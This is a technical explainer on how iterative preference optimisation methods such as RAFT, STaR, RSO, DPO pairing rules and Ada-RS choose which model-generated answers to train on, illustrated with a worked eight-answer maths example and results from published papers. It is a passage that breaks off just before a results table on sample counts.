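# Filtering by rejection in iterative preference optimisation: how training pairs are chosen, why filtering stabilises training, and what it costs in diversity

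## Training a language model on its own scored answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it in a second phase called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three parts: instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns which of several answers people like better; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning usually starts from answers that someone else has written, but in the other two parts the model can write its own training text, as long as there is a way to grade it.

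In iterative preference optimisation, a model answers each prompt several times, a scorer grades the answers, a filter discards some of them, and an optimiser trains the model on the rest. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several related methods on mathematics problems and concluded that the selection of samples matters more than the design of the algorithm that trains on them.

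### One question, eight answers

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π. For a prompt x, the policy is a probability distribution over every possible response y. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so people work with its logarithm. A 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.8 has a log-probability of about −45.

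A *rollout* is one response drawn at random from the policy, and a *group* is all the rollouts for one prompt in one round. Take an invented case, in which a model answers a single maths question eight times:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | correct | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reward score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

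H is gibberish. The other seven are readable attempts at a solution.

A *verifier* is a rule-based check that marks each response right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a known one. The check can be a simple exact match of strings. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a toolkit that also accepts different written forms of the same number, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Both kinds of check look only at the final answer, so a correct answer passes even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

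The scores come from a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on pairs of responses where somebody has marked the better one. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(first beats second) = σ(score of first − score of second), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. In the example, the reward model ranks A above H with a probability of 99%, but A above D with only 55%. It ranks D above C with a probability of 79%, although D is wrong and C is right. Lambert calls this sort of reward signal a proxy at best, and D shows why, since a fluent and perhaps well laid out answer can score highly even when it is wrong.

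### The cycle, step by step

For example, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and used the GSM8K training set, which has about 7,500 grade-school math word problems with known answers.

1. *Sample.* The current model writes 30 solutions to every problem. The sampling temperature, a setting that makes the draws more varied as it rises, was 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two, because the team wanted enough wrong answers to be left once the model had improved.
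2. *Score.* A verifier gives each solution 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not.
3. *Filter.* The script splits the solutions into correct and incorrect and matches them up into ten *preference pairs* per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Problems without any incorrect solution drop out, as do examples too long for the model's context. The human-written solution joins the correct pile so that it is never empty. Some 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remain.
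4. *Train.* Starting from the current model, the optimiser runs for up to 5,000 steps on those pairs.
5. *Repeat.* The new model goes back to step 1 and writes new solutions to the same problems.

Step 3 needs a different rule when a reward model replaces the verifier. Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which in the example gives A over H. On their maths problems, they picked one correct and one incorrect response at random, which in the example gives fifteen possible pairs.

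### The DPO loss

Step 4 needs a loss function that can learn from pairs. The older approach trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high average reward that stayed close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The quantity to maximise was

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the detour through reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The best policy for that objective has a known form: it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turn the formula round and it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

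reward(y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt term involves a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels. Write Δ(y) for log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is then

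loss = −log σ( β·Δ(chosen) − β·Δ(rejected) )

and its gradient is

∇loss = −β · σ( β·Δ(rejected) − β·Δ(chosen) ) · [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, so a gradient descent step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The σ in front is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both Δs are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues settled on, and that after some training A has gained 5 units of log-probability while D has lost 15. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the weight on the pair "A over D" has dropped to 0.12. If A had lost 5 units and D had gained 15, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues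 found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

"Wrong order" here means wrong relative to the reference model. If D was far more probable than A at the start, it may still be more probable after the weight has shrunk to almost nothing, because the loss compares how much the two probabilities have changed, not the probabilities themselves. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

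The plain DPO loss does not use the reward scores. "A over D", where the scores differ by 0.2 points, and "A over H", where they differ by 5, both enter the loss as a pair with one answer marked better. The size of the gap can therefore affect training only at the earlier filtering step.

### Fixed data and fresh data

DPO began as a method for a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling pairs from the reference model once, having people label them, and training on the result, though in practice many teams reuse a public dataset. Because the data stay fixed while the policy changes, the model eventually trains on mistakes it no longer makes. Iterative DPO keeps the same loss but samples and labels new pairs from the current model in every round. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes it as an on-policy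 method, meaning one that learns from the policy's own current output. This is not quite accurate, because all the samples in a round come from the model that began it, and they grow stale as training continues.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of stale samples by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varying the number of optimiser steps between refreshes of the model that writes the samples. On Math500, a set of competition problems, the model scored 47.4% before this training and 53.7% after DPO on samples from the starting model alone. Refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9%, every 10 steps 57.2%, and every step 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following in which another model acts as judge, the win rate was 53.2% without refreshes and 83.1% with a refresh at every step. So fresh samples help a good deal, though in this one model family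 the sampling model need not be refreshed at every step. Similarly, Pang and colleagues found that doubling the number of pairs in a single round raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%.

When training runs for several rounds, the reference model can be updated each round or kept fixed. Pang and colleagues reset it to the previous round's model each round, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) formulates iterative DPO in the same way. *SVSR* (2026), a training scheme for models that reason about images, keeps the reference fixed at the model from before the first round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the reference is the model each cycle starts from. This is the previous cycle's model in the set-up where training continues, and the initial model in the set-up where each cycle begins afresh.

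β limits the model's total distance from its starting point if the reference is fixed, but only the distance covered in each round if the reference moves, so the total can grow over successive rounds. A fixed reference is not necessarily safer, however. In online DPO runs on maths, Lanchantin and colleagues found that keeping the reference fixed raised the risk of responses collapsing to very short ones, and validation reward fell when this happened.

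### Three methods for comparison

Several experiments on filters use training methods other than DPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the methods in a common framework. Each method sums the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, with each gradient multiplied by a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the responses come from and how they set the coefficients. A positive coefficient makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out.

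*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* gives a coefficient of one to the responses that pass the filter and zero to the rest, which makes it ordinary imitation training on the model's own best responses. RAFT, the version that Xiong and colleagues study, repeats this in rounds, each time sampling from the current model and keeping the responses with the highest reward.

*Reinforce*, which Williams published in 1992, uses the reward itself as the coefficient. If a verifier gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones with equal weight.

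*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (*GRPO*). Its coefficient is a response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so a response is judged only against the other responses in its group. GRPO also clips the update when a token's probability has moved too far since sampling, and adds a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model.

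The coefficients for the eight answers are as follows, ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and any adjustment for length. The DPO coefficients are for the first step, with the single pair "A over D" and β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, verifier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce, verifier (±1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
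| GRPO, verifier | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| GRPO, reward model | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.34 | −0.20 | −0.34 | −2.35 |
| DPO, one pair | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the signs and zeros are comparable across rows, because each method has its own learning rate, which affects the sizes. With reward-model scores, GRPO pushes the wrong answer D up almost as strongly as A. It gives no push to C, which is correct but has a score exactly equal to the group's average of 0.5.

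### Two meanings of "reject"

The literature uses "reject" in two nearly opposite senses. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, rejecting a response means throwing it away. In DPO, the rejected response is the worse one in a pair, and the optimiser trains against it. Here, *rejected* has only the DPO sense, and a response that a filter removes is *discarded*. When the filter forms the pair "A over D", D is rejected and the other six responses are discarded, including B and C, which are good.

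Discarding a wrong answer does not keep its probability fixed, because all responses share the same network weights and training on one changes the probabilities of similar ones. Pang and colleagues trained their model to imitate the correct solutions from the first round and tracked the incorrect ones, which were left out of training. The log-probabilities of the incorrect solutions also rose, and stayed close to those of the correct ones. This model reached 65.2% on GSM8K. Training on the same correct solutions with the DPO term added, which pushed down the probabilities of the incorrect ones, gave 73.1%. Pang and colleagues hypothesise that this contrast explains why rejected responses help, which is reasonable, though the evidence comes from one model on one set of problems. Whether an answer like H is discarded or used as the rejected response in a pair can therefore affect the trained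 model.

### What "stable" can mean

Training sometimes fails obviously. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their DPO runs frequently diverged without warning, and they reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. More often, training deteriorates gradually, and whether a run counts as stable depends on which of four quantities is measured.

The *log-probability of the chosen responses* is the measure most closely tied to the loss. Pang and colleagues plotted it against training steps, alongside the log-probability of the rejected responses, for plain DPO and for their own loss, which adds an imitation term on the chosen response. The gap between the two kept widening in both cases, which lowers the DPO loss. But the log-probability of the chosen responses fell under plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Lanchantin and colleagues, who generated fresh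 pairs throughout training, saw no substantial fall and found no benefit from the extra term. The fall therefore occurs only in some DPO set-ups.

*KL divergence from the initial policy* measures how far the model has moved from where it started. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the current and initial models. *DeepSeekMath* uses a variant that is never negative, computing q − log q − 1 for each token, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model changes from round to round, the KL term in the loss no longer measures distance from the initial policy, which must be computed separately. A model has to move to learn, so a large value is not bad in itself. *PILAF* (2025), a study of how to sample responses for preference labelling, accordingly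 plots reward against KL, with a dot for every 50 training steps, to show how far the model moved for each gain in reward.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a single next-token distribution it is −Σ p log p. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged this over all the tokens in their rollouts. On maths it fell steeply in every regime except DPO on fixed data. They point out that this exception may be an artefact, because the rollouts there come from the old model and might not show a loss of entropy in the new one. Low entropy is a particular problem for the cycle because the filter has little to choose between when a group's answers are nearly identical.

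*Held-out accuracy from round to round*, the measure most people care about in the end, is the share of problems the model solves on a test set not used in training. Pang and colleagues report 55.6% on GSM8K before training, then 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over successive rounds. Accuracy never falls, so the procedure is stable by this measure, but the gains shrink from 17.5 points to half a point, and the team suspects that reusing the same problems sets a ceiling. On AMC23, another maths test, Lanchantin and colleagues report 35.1% for a refresh every 100 steps and 32.9% for a refresh at every step. Each figure has a standard error above five points, so the 2.2-point gap is too small to show that either schedule is better.

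## Accepting or discarding single answers

The simplest filters keep or discard responses in the training data one at a time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs only this kind of filter, and Lambert ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods of preference tuning. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling is an exact method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. Developers of language models mostly use the term loosely to mean keeping the highest-scoring responses, but the exact method is also used in DPO training.

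### RAFT

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the loose version in its plainest form. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, split each round into three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses.

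Step 3 uses the same loss as instruction tuning,

loss = −Σ log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over the kept responses and their prompts. The rounds continue until the average reward levels off.

On the example question, this filter keeps A and discards the other seven answers. When a verifier replaces the reward model, several responses can tie for the highest reward, and Xiong and colleagues keep all the correct ones, here A, B and C. If the reward model had mistakenly scored D at 2.1 instead of 1.8, the reward-model filter would have kept only D, a wrong answer, for training.

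Dong and colleagues justify the procedure with an idealised case. If a model could represent any distribution, the policy with the highest average reward would always give the best response. Nobody can search all possible responses, so the best of K samples stands in for the best response, and this substitute improves as the model does. Increasing K also improves it, but slowly. When rewards lie in a range of width B, the best of K samples beats the average response by at most B·√(½ log K), so going from 8 samples to 32 raises that limit by only 29%. In their experiments on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 samples per prompt, or more.

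RAFT ranks responses within each prompt, so the scale of the rewards does not matter. Lambert describes an alternative that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. In his example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the top five include two responses to one prompt and none to another. Pooling is risky with a Bradley–Terry reward model because its training depends only on score differences within a prompt, so a high score may partly reflect the prompt. Dong and colleagues give this as one reason for treating each prompt separately.

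RAFT does not by default limit how far the model drifts from the initial model, π₀. Dong and colleagues offer the option of subtracting β·[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] from each score before ranking, which lowers the score of a response that training has already made more likely. With K = 8, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to π₀ and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Because the fluency of the text hardly changed, they leave the choice to the user.

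The leading method at the time was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has to hold four networks in memory. RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO (2.29 against 2.08), and on 100 prompts human judges preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times. Two years later, Xiong and colleagues found RAFT competitive with GRPO on maths, although RAFT's policy entropy fell quickly.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the filter. Lambert suggests training a second model on one random response per prompt as a control, with everything else kept the same. If the model trained on reward-selected responses does no better, then either the reward model fails to score good answers above bad ones or the samples were too similar for the choice to matter.

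### STaR

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), came a year before RAFT and differs from it in both sampling and training. The prompt gave GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. The model gave one answer per question by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If the final answer matched the known one, the reasoning and answer went into the training set.

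RAFT keeps training the current model, whereas STaR fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round on the newly collected answers. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting. The newly trained model generates the answers for the next round, so progress carries over only through the data.

Zelikman and colleagues also connect the filter to reinforcement learning, since it amounts to Reinforce with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR only approximates the Reinforce gradient, because the gradient requires random samples and greedy decoding gives only one answer. They accept a possible bias in return for less noise. The example shows this bias, since the model solves the question three times in eight. If its most probable answer is wrong, STaR discards the question for that round, while RAFT with a verifier would have three correct answers to train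 on.

Questions that the model always gets wrong never enter the training set, so STaR eventually stops improving. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second attempt at each failed question, with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning led to that answer, they removed the hint and added the reasoning to the training set as though the model had generated it without help. The filter is weak here because the prompt already contains the answer. Even so, the full procedure scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

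### The exact recipe

Keeping only the top answer puts complete trust in the scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, went back to the statistical procedure to get a filter with adjustable trust, and called the method RSO. They wanted training responses to come from the policy that DPO is trying to reach, which is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective:

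π*(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_old is the model before this training, r is the reward score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Before training, we have no model that samples from π*, but we can sample answers from π_old and discard some so that the rest follow π*.

1. Divide the target by the old policy. The ratio is exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which shows how over- or under-represented each response is in the draws.
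2. Find the largest value of this ratio and call it M. It belongs to the response with the highest reward, so M = exp(r_max/β) / Z.
3. Accept each draw with probability equal to its own ratio divided by M. The unknown Z cancels:

P(accept y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

We can check the result by multiplying the probability of drawing y, π_old(y|x), by the probability of accepting it, π*(y|x) / (M·π_old(y|x)), which gives π*(y|x)/M. Since M is the same for every response, the accepted responses follow the distribution π* exactly. The filter needs only the scores, not the language model's probabilities. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) derives the same formula and applies it to "latent thoughts", reasoning that a model carries out in internal vectors instead of text.

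The table gives the acceptance probabilities for the eight answers at three values of β, in order of score.

| | A | D | B | E | C | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reward score | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
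| β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| β = 5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

At β = 0.5, the filter accepts 2.3 answers on average, and the gibberish answer H has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being accepted. Wrong answers make up 62.5% of the group but only about 38% of the expected number accepted. Yet D, which is wrong, survives nearly twice as often as B and about 13 times as often as C, both of which are correct. The method is guaranteed to sample from the policy that is best *according to the reward model*, so a high reward for D also raises D's probability under that policy. If a verifier's scores of 1 and 0 were used instead, at the same β all three correct answers would survive with certainty and each wrong one with probability 0.14.

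The reward model in RSO matched human preferences on only 73% of held-out pairs of summaries and 70% of pairs of assistant replies, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β if the reward model is accurate and a larger one if it is not. In practice, they chose β by its results on validation data.

The right β also depends on the scale of the reward. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score, so a value that suits one reward model may be far too strict for another. Liu and colleagues scored a response by the log-odds that it would beat a baseline response, so at β = 0.5 the acceptance probability is the square of the ratio between a response's odds and the best response's odds. If the best candidate has 8 to 1 odds of beating the baseline and another has 4 to 1, the second is accepted a quarter of the time.

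### From 64 candidates to four pairs

Nobody knows the true r_max, the highest reward among all possible responses, so RSO samples 64 candidates per prompt and uses the highest score among them. This estimate can be too low, which makes the filter too lenient. Without A in the example group, D would be the top answer and certain to survive.

The script goes through the candidates and accepts each one with the probability above. It then removes the accepted responses from the pool, recalculates r_max from the rest and makes another pass, until it has eight. Every pass accepts at least one response, since the best remaining candidate always has probability 1. Suppose the first pass over the example accepts A and D. The new r_max is 1.5, so B is certain to be accepted on the next pass, and E's chance rises from 0.14 to 0.37.

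When β is close to zero, only the best remaining candidate has a real chance of acceptance in each pass, so eight passes collect the eight highest scorers. This is "top k of N" selection with k = 8 and N = 64, and RAFT's filter is the case k = 1. When β is very large, every candidate considered is accepted, so the eight are a random selection from the 64.

The filter outputs single responses, but DPO needs pairs. RSO splits the eight responses into four pairs and uses the reward model to label the better response in each. Both responses in a pair have passed the filter, so even the rejected one is often a fairly good answer. If A and D are paired, DPO trains on "A over D", which is a useful comparison. But if D and B are paired, the reward model labels D as better, and training pushes the policy towards a wrong answer and away from a correct one. Because the same model filters and labels,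 its errors affect both which responses are kept and which are preferred.

Liu and colleagues argue that pairs should come from π* because π* is the policy that DPO estimates. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the preference formula in DPO holds for pairs from any source. With limited data, however, the source determines which responses the fitted model ranks most accurately, and it is reasonable to want that accuracy for responses the trained model will produce. Whether this helps much needs to be tested experimentally.

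### RSO's results in 2023

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the main policy was T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant dialogues. They compared three sources of pairs: an existing dataset with human labels, the model's own samples without a filter, and the model's own samples after the RSO filter. The reward model labelled the pairs in the last two sets, and the DPO loss was the same throughout. The automatic judge's figure in the table is the share of cases in which another language model preferred the trained model's output to a reference text. Human raters saw the outputs of all three versions side by side and picked the best, or none.

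| Source of the pairs | Summaries, automatic judge | Summaries, human choice | Dialogue, automatic judge | Dialogue, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Own samples, no filter | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Own samples, RSO filter | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

The last two rows show the effect of the filter. On dialogue, it added 1.4 points according to the automatic judge, while switching from the old dataset to the model's own samples added 15.6. On summaries, the filter added 2.9 points by the same measure, but human raters saw a much bigger difference and even preferred the old dataset to the unfiltered samples. With a larger, 11-billion-parameter policy, the filter added 0.4 points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogue, again according to the automatic judge.

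Part of the gain may come from having 64 candidates to choose from. Liu and colleagues also paired all 64 without filtering, which gave 68.8% on summaries. Running a knockout tournament, in which the winners of each round were paired again, raised the result to 71.1%, less than a point below RSO. That gap is small, given that the same study reports the table's unfiltered setting as 68.5% elsewhere instead of 69.0%. A tournament also favours high scorers, so random acceptance is only one way to put more weight on good candidates.

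Of the β values tested (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the best win rate on summaries, which supports some leniency over a strict top k. RSO also did far better than RAFT, which reached 53.8% on summaries. That comparison is hard to interpret because the methods differed in more than the filter. RAFT had a single round and trained by imitation, while RSO trained on pairs.

### Ada-RS

Random acceptance with an exponential rule is still in use. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, used it to teach a shopping assistant when to reason before acting. The model, Qwen3-8B, can write out its reasoning before it calls a tool such as a product search, but for a simple request the reasoning costs time and adds nothing. They gave each response the reward

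r = (1 if the tool call is correct, otherwise 0) − α · s · (number of sentences of reasoning)

where s is the share of the group that is correct. On an easy request s is close to 1 and long reasoning costs the most. On a hard one s is small, and the model can reason at length for almost nothing.

Ada-RS has one filter for DPO and another for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The DPO filter accepts or discards whole pairs, with probability

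exp( (gap − largest gap) / β_rs )

where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses and β_rs plays the role of β in RSO. (The published pseudocode subtracts rewards in the order of listing, so the rule works as intended only if the better response comes first.) Take six responses to one request, three of them with 12 sentences of reasoning and three with none, and let α = 0.01 and β_rs = 0.1. If all six are correct, the short ones earn 1 and the long ones 0.88. The largest gap is 0.12, so every pair of a short answer over a long one passes, and DPO learns to be brief. Now let one of the long answers be wrong. The largest gap jumps to 1.1, and a pair of correct answers that differ only in length has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all the surviving pairs then have the wrong answer as the rejected response. In effect, the filter teaches brevity only on requests that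 the model already handles reliably.

For DAPO, the filter judges single responses again. It accepts each with probability

min( 1, exp( z / β_rs ) )

where z is the response's GRPO coefficient, which is zero at the group's average. Everything at or above the average survives, which makes the rule much gentler than RSO's in the middle of the range. With the reward-model scores of the running example and β_rs = 0.5, it always keeps C, whose score is exactly average and which RSO would discard 95% of the time. F survives with probability 0.67, G with 0.51 and H with 0.01.

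Ge and colleagues tested the assistant on 2,510 tool calls. For the DPO version, they drew six responses per request from a teacher model, half with reasoning switched on and half with it off, and varied the strictness of the filter:

| β_rs | Pairs kept | Correct tool calls | Responses with reasoning | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 50.6% | 237 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 50.5% | 233 |
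| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 6.1% | 88 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 85 |
| ≈ 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 13.0% | 87 |

Accuracy rose by almost six points as the filter became stricter, while training time fell to a tenth of what the full set of pairs would need. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance in a test of this size. RSO did best with a moderate β, but here even the strictest setting did not reduce accuracy, probably because these rewards come from checking the tool call, which is more reliable than a reward model's score. But a stricter filter also means less training, and Ge and colleagues did not separate the two effects by training on a random tenth of the pairs.

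The DAPO version showed a smaller gain, from 86.3% correct at β_rs = 1 to 88.0% at 0.1, with about 46% of the responses kept. Changing the reward had a larger effect here than changing the filter. When Ge and colleagues cut α from 0.005 to 0.001 and left β_rs at 0.1, accuracy dropped to 73.4% and the model reasoned on 94% of requests.

The filter also failed with the plain DPO loss. All the DPO results in the table use a loss with an added imitation term on the chosen response, like the one Pang and colleagues used. Without that term, at β_rs = 0.1, accuracy was 63.8%, the model reasoned on every request, and its outputs averaged 452 tokens instead of 88. So careful selection did not make up for an unsuitable loss, at least for this one model on synthetic shopping conversations.

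## Choosing the better and the worse answer of a pair

Eight answers can form 28 pairs, of which a DPO filter usually keeps one or a few. The verifier or the reward scores determine which answer in a pair is better, but researchers disagree about how far apart the two answers should be.

### Pairing rules on the example group

The loosest rule ranks any correct answer above any wrong one. Pang and colleagues pair correct solutions with wrong ones in order, returning to the top of either list when it runs out, until they have ten pairs. Without the human-written solution, the example gives A over D, B over E, C over F, A over G, B over H, C over D, A over E, B over F, C over G and A over H. All eight answers are used, so this filter discards some pairs but no answers. On a nearly solved problem with only one wrong answer, that answer is rejected in all ten pairs.

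Errors in the reward scores do not affect the labels here, because the labels come from the verifier. The reward model would reverse three of the fifteen possible pairs: B over D, C over D and C over E. But the rule does not control how different the two answers are, so C over F and A over H count equally.

For open-ended requests, the usual rule chooses the highest-scoring answer and rejects the lowest-scoring one, here A and H. H is gibberish, so the two are easy to tell apart, but the pair doesn't teach the model why A is better than D. Like RAFT's filter, the rule also relies entirely on the reward model, so a wrong answer with the top score would become the chosen response.

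Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, combined the two kinds of score. They keep the pair of highest over lowest and add pairs that correct the reward model's mistakes:

1. Count the correct answers in the group and call the number k.
2. Rank all the answers by reward score and take the top k.
3. Use any wrong answer among these, which they call an *offset* sample, as the rejected response in a new pair, with a top-scoring correct answer as the chosen one.

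The example has three correct answers, A, B and C, but the three with the highest scores are A, D and B. Because D is wrong, the filter adds a pair that prefers A over D to the usual pair, which prefers A over H. If the reward model had ranked the three correct answers first, the filter would have added no pair. The extra pair is meant to stop the policy from learning to write wrong answers that score well.

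| Rule | Pairs from the example | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct over any wrong | up to 15, such as C over F | verifier |
| Highest over lowest | A over H | reward model |
| Highest over lowest, with offset | A over H and A over D | both |

None of these rules considers how unusual an answer is, as diversity-aware pairing does.

### One round of DPO on maths problems

Tu and colleagues compared the rules on three models, using eight sampled answers to each problem in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model scores a whole answer, while a process reward model scores every step, and the lowest step score becomes the answer's score. Both needed only tens of thousands of training examples, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, marked the steps. The table gives the average accuracy on four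 maths tests before and after a single round of DPO.

| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.7% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| Random correct over random wrong | 63.0% | 53.7% | 25.7% |
| Highest over lowest, outcome reward model | 62.2% | 54.1% | 25.4% |
| Highest over lowest, process reward model | 62.8% | 53.9% | 26.4% |
| Process reward model with offset | 64.0% | 53.9% | 26.5% |

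On Qwen2.5-7B, every rule added at least 5.5 points, and the best and worst rules were 1.8 points apart. The offset rule did best, beating random correct-over-wrong pairs by one point. On MATH-500, one of the four tests, it led by 75.8% to 74.2%, or eight problems out of 500. It had no advantage on the 3-billion-parameter model, and it also produces extra pairs, which could help regardless of what they contain. The verifier alone therefore did about as well as the trained reward models, with no extra computation. Labels still matter, since accuracy dropped sharply when Tu and colleagues reversed a large share of them.

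The Llama model hardly improved under any rule. Tu and colleagues attribute this to its weaker starting point, but a shortage of correct answers can't be the whole explanation. The model solved 21.6% of MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, yet at least one of eight samples was correct on 48.2%. If the training problems were similarly difficult, the filter could still find a correct and a wrong answer for nearly half of them. The model family isn't an obvious barrier either, since the Llama 3.1 model that Lanchantin and colleagues trained gained six points on the same test from DPO on fixed samples, though it started from a much higher score.

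For their longest run, Tu and colleagues went back to simply pairing a correct answer with a wrong one. Six rounds of training on about 8,000 problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five harder maths tests from 32.0% to 48.2%. Other teams' models, trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning with a verifier, scored between 43.7% and 48.7%. Tu and colleagues didn't repeat the run with another pairing rule, so it shows only that the simplest rule can be good enough.

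### More samples, worse pairs

When a reward model picks the answers, the best of 200 should be better than the best of five. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing pairs from more answers also improves the trained model. The four starting models were the developers' Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the base versions of both, which the researchers first fine-tuned on dialogues. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, between 5 and 200 times. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair for DPO.

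The main measure was the win rate against a baseline model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled by a statistical correction for the judge model's bias towards longer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.75% before training and the following after it:

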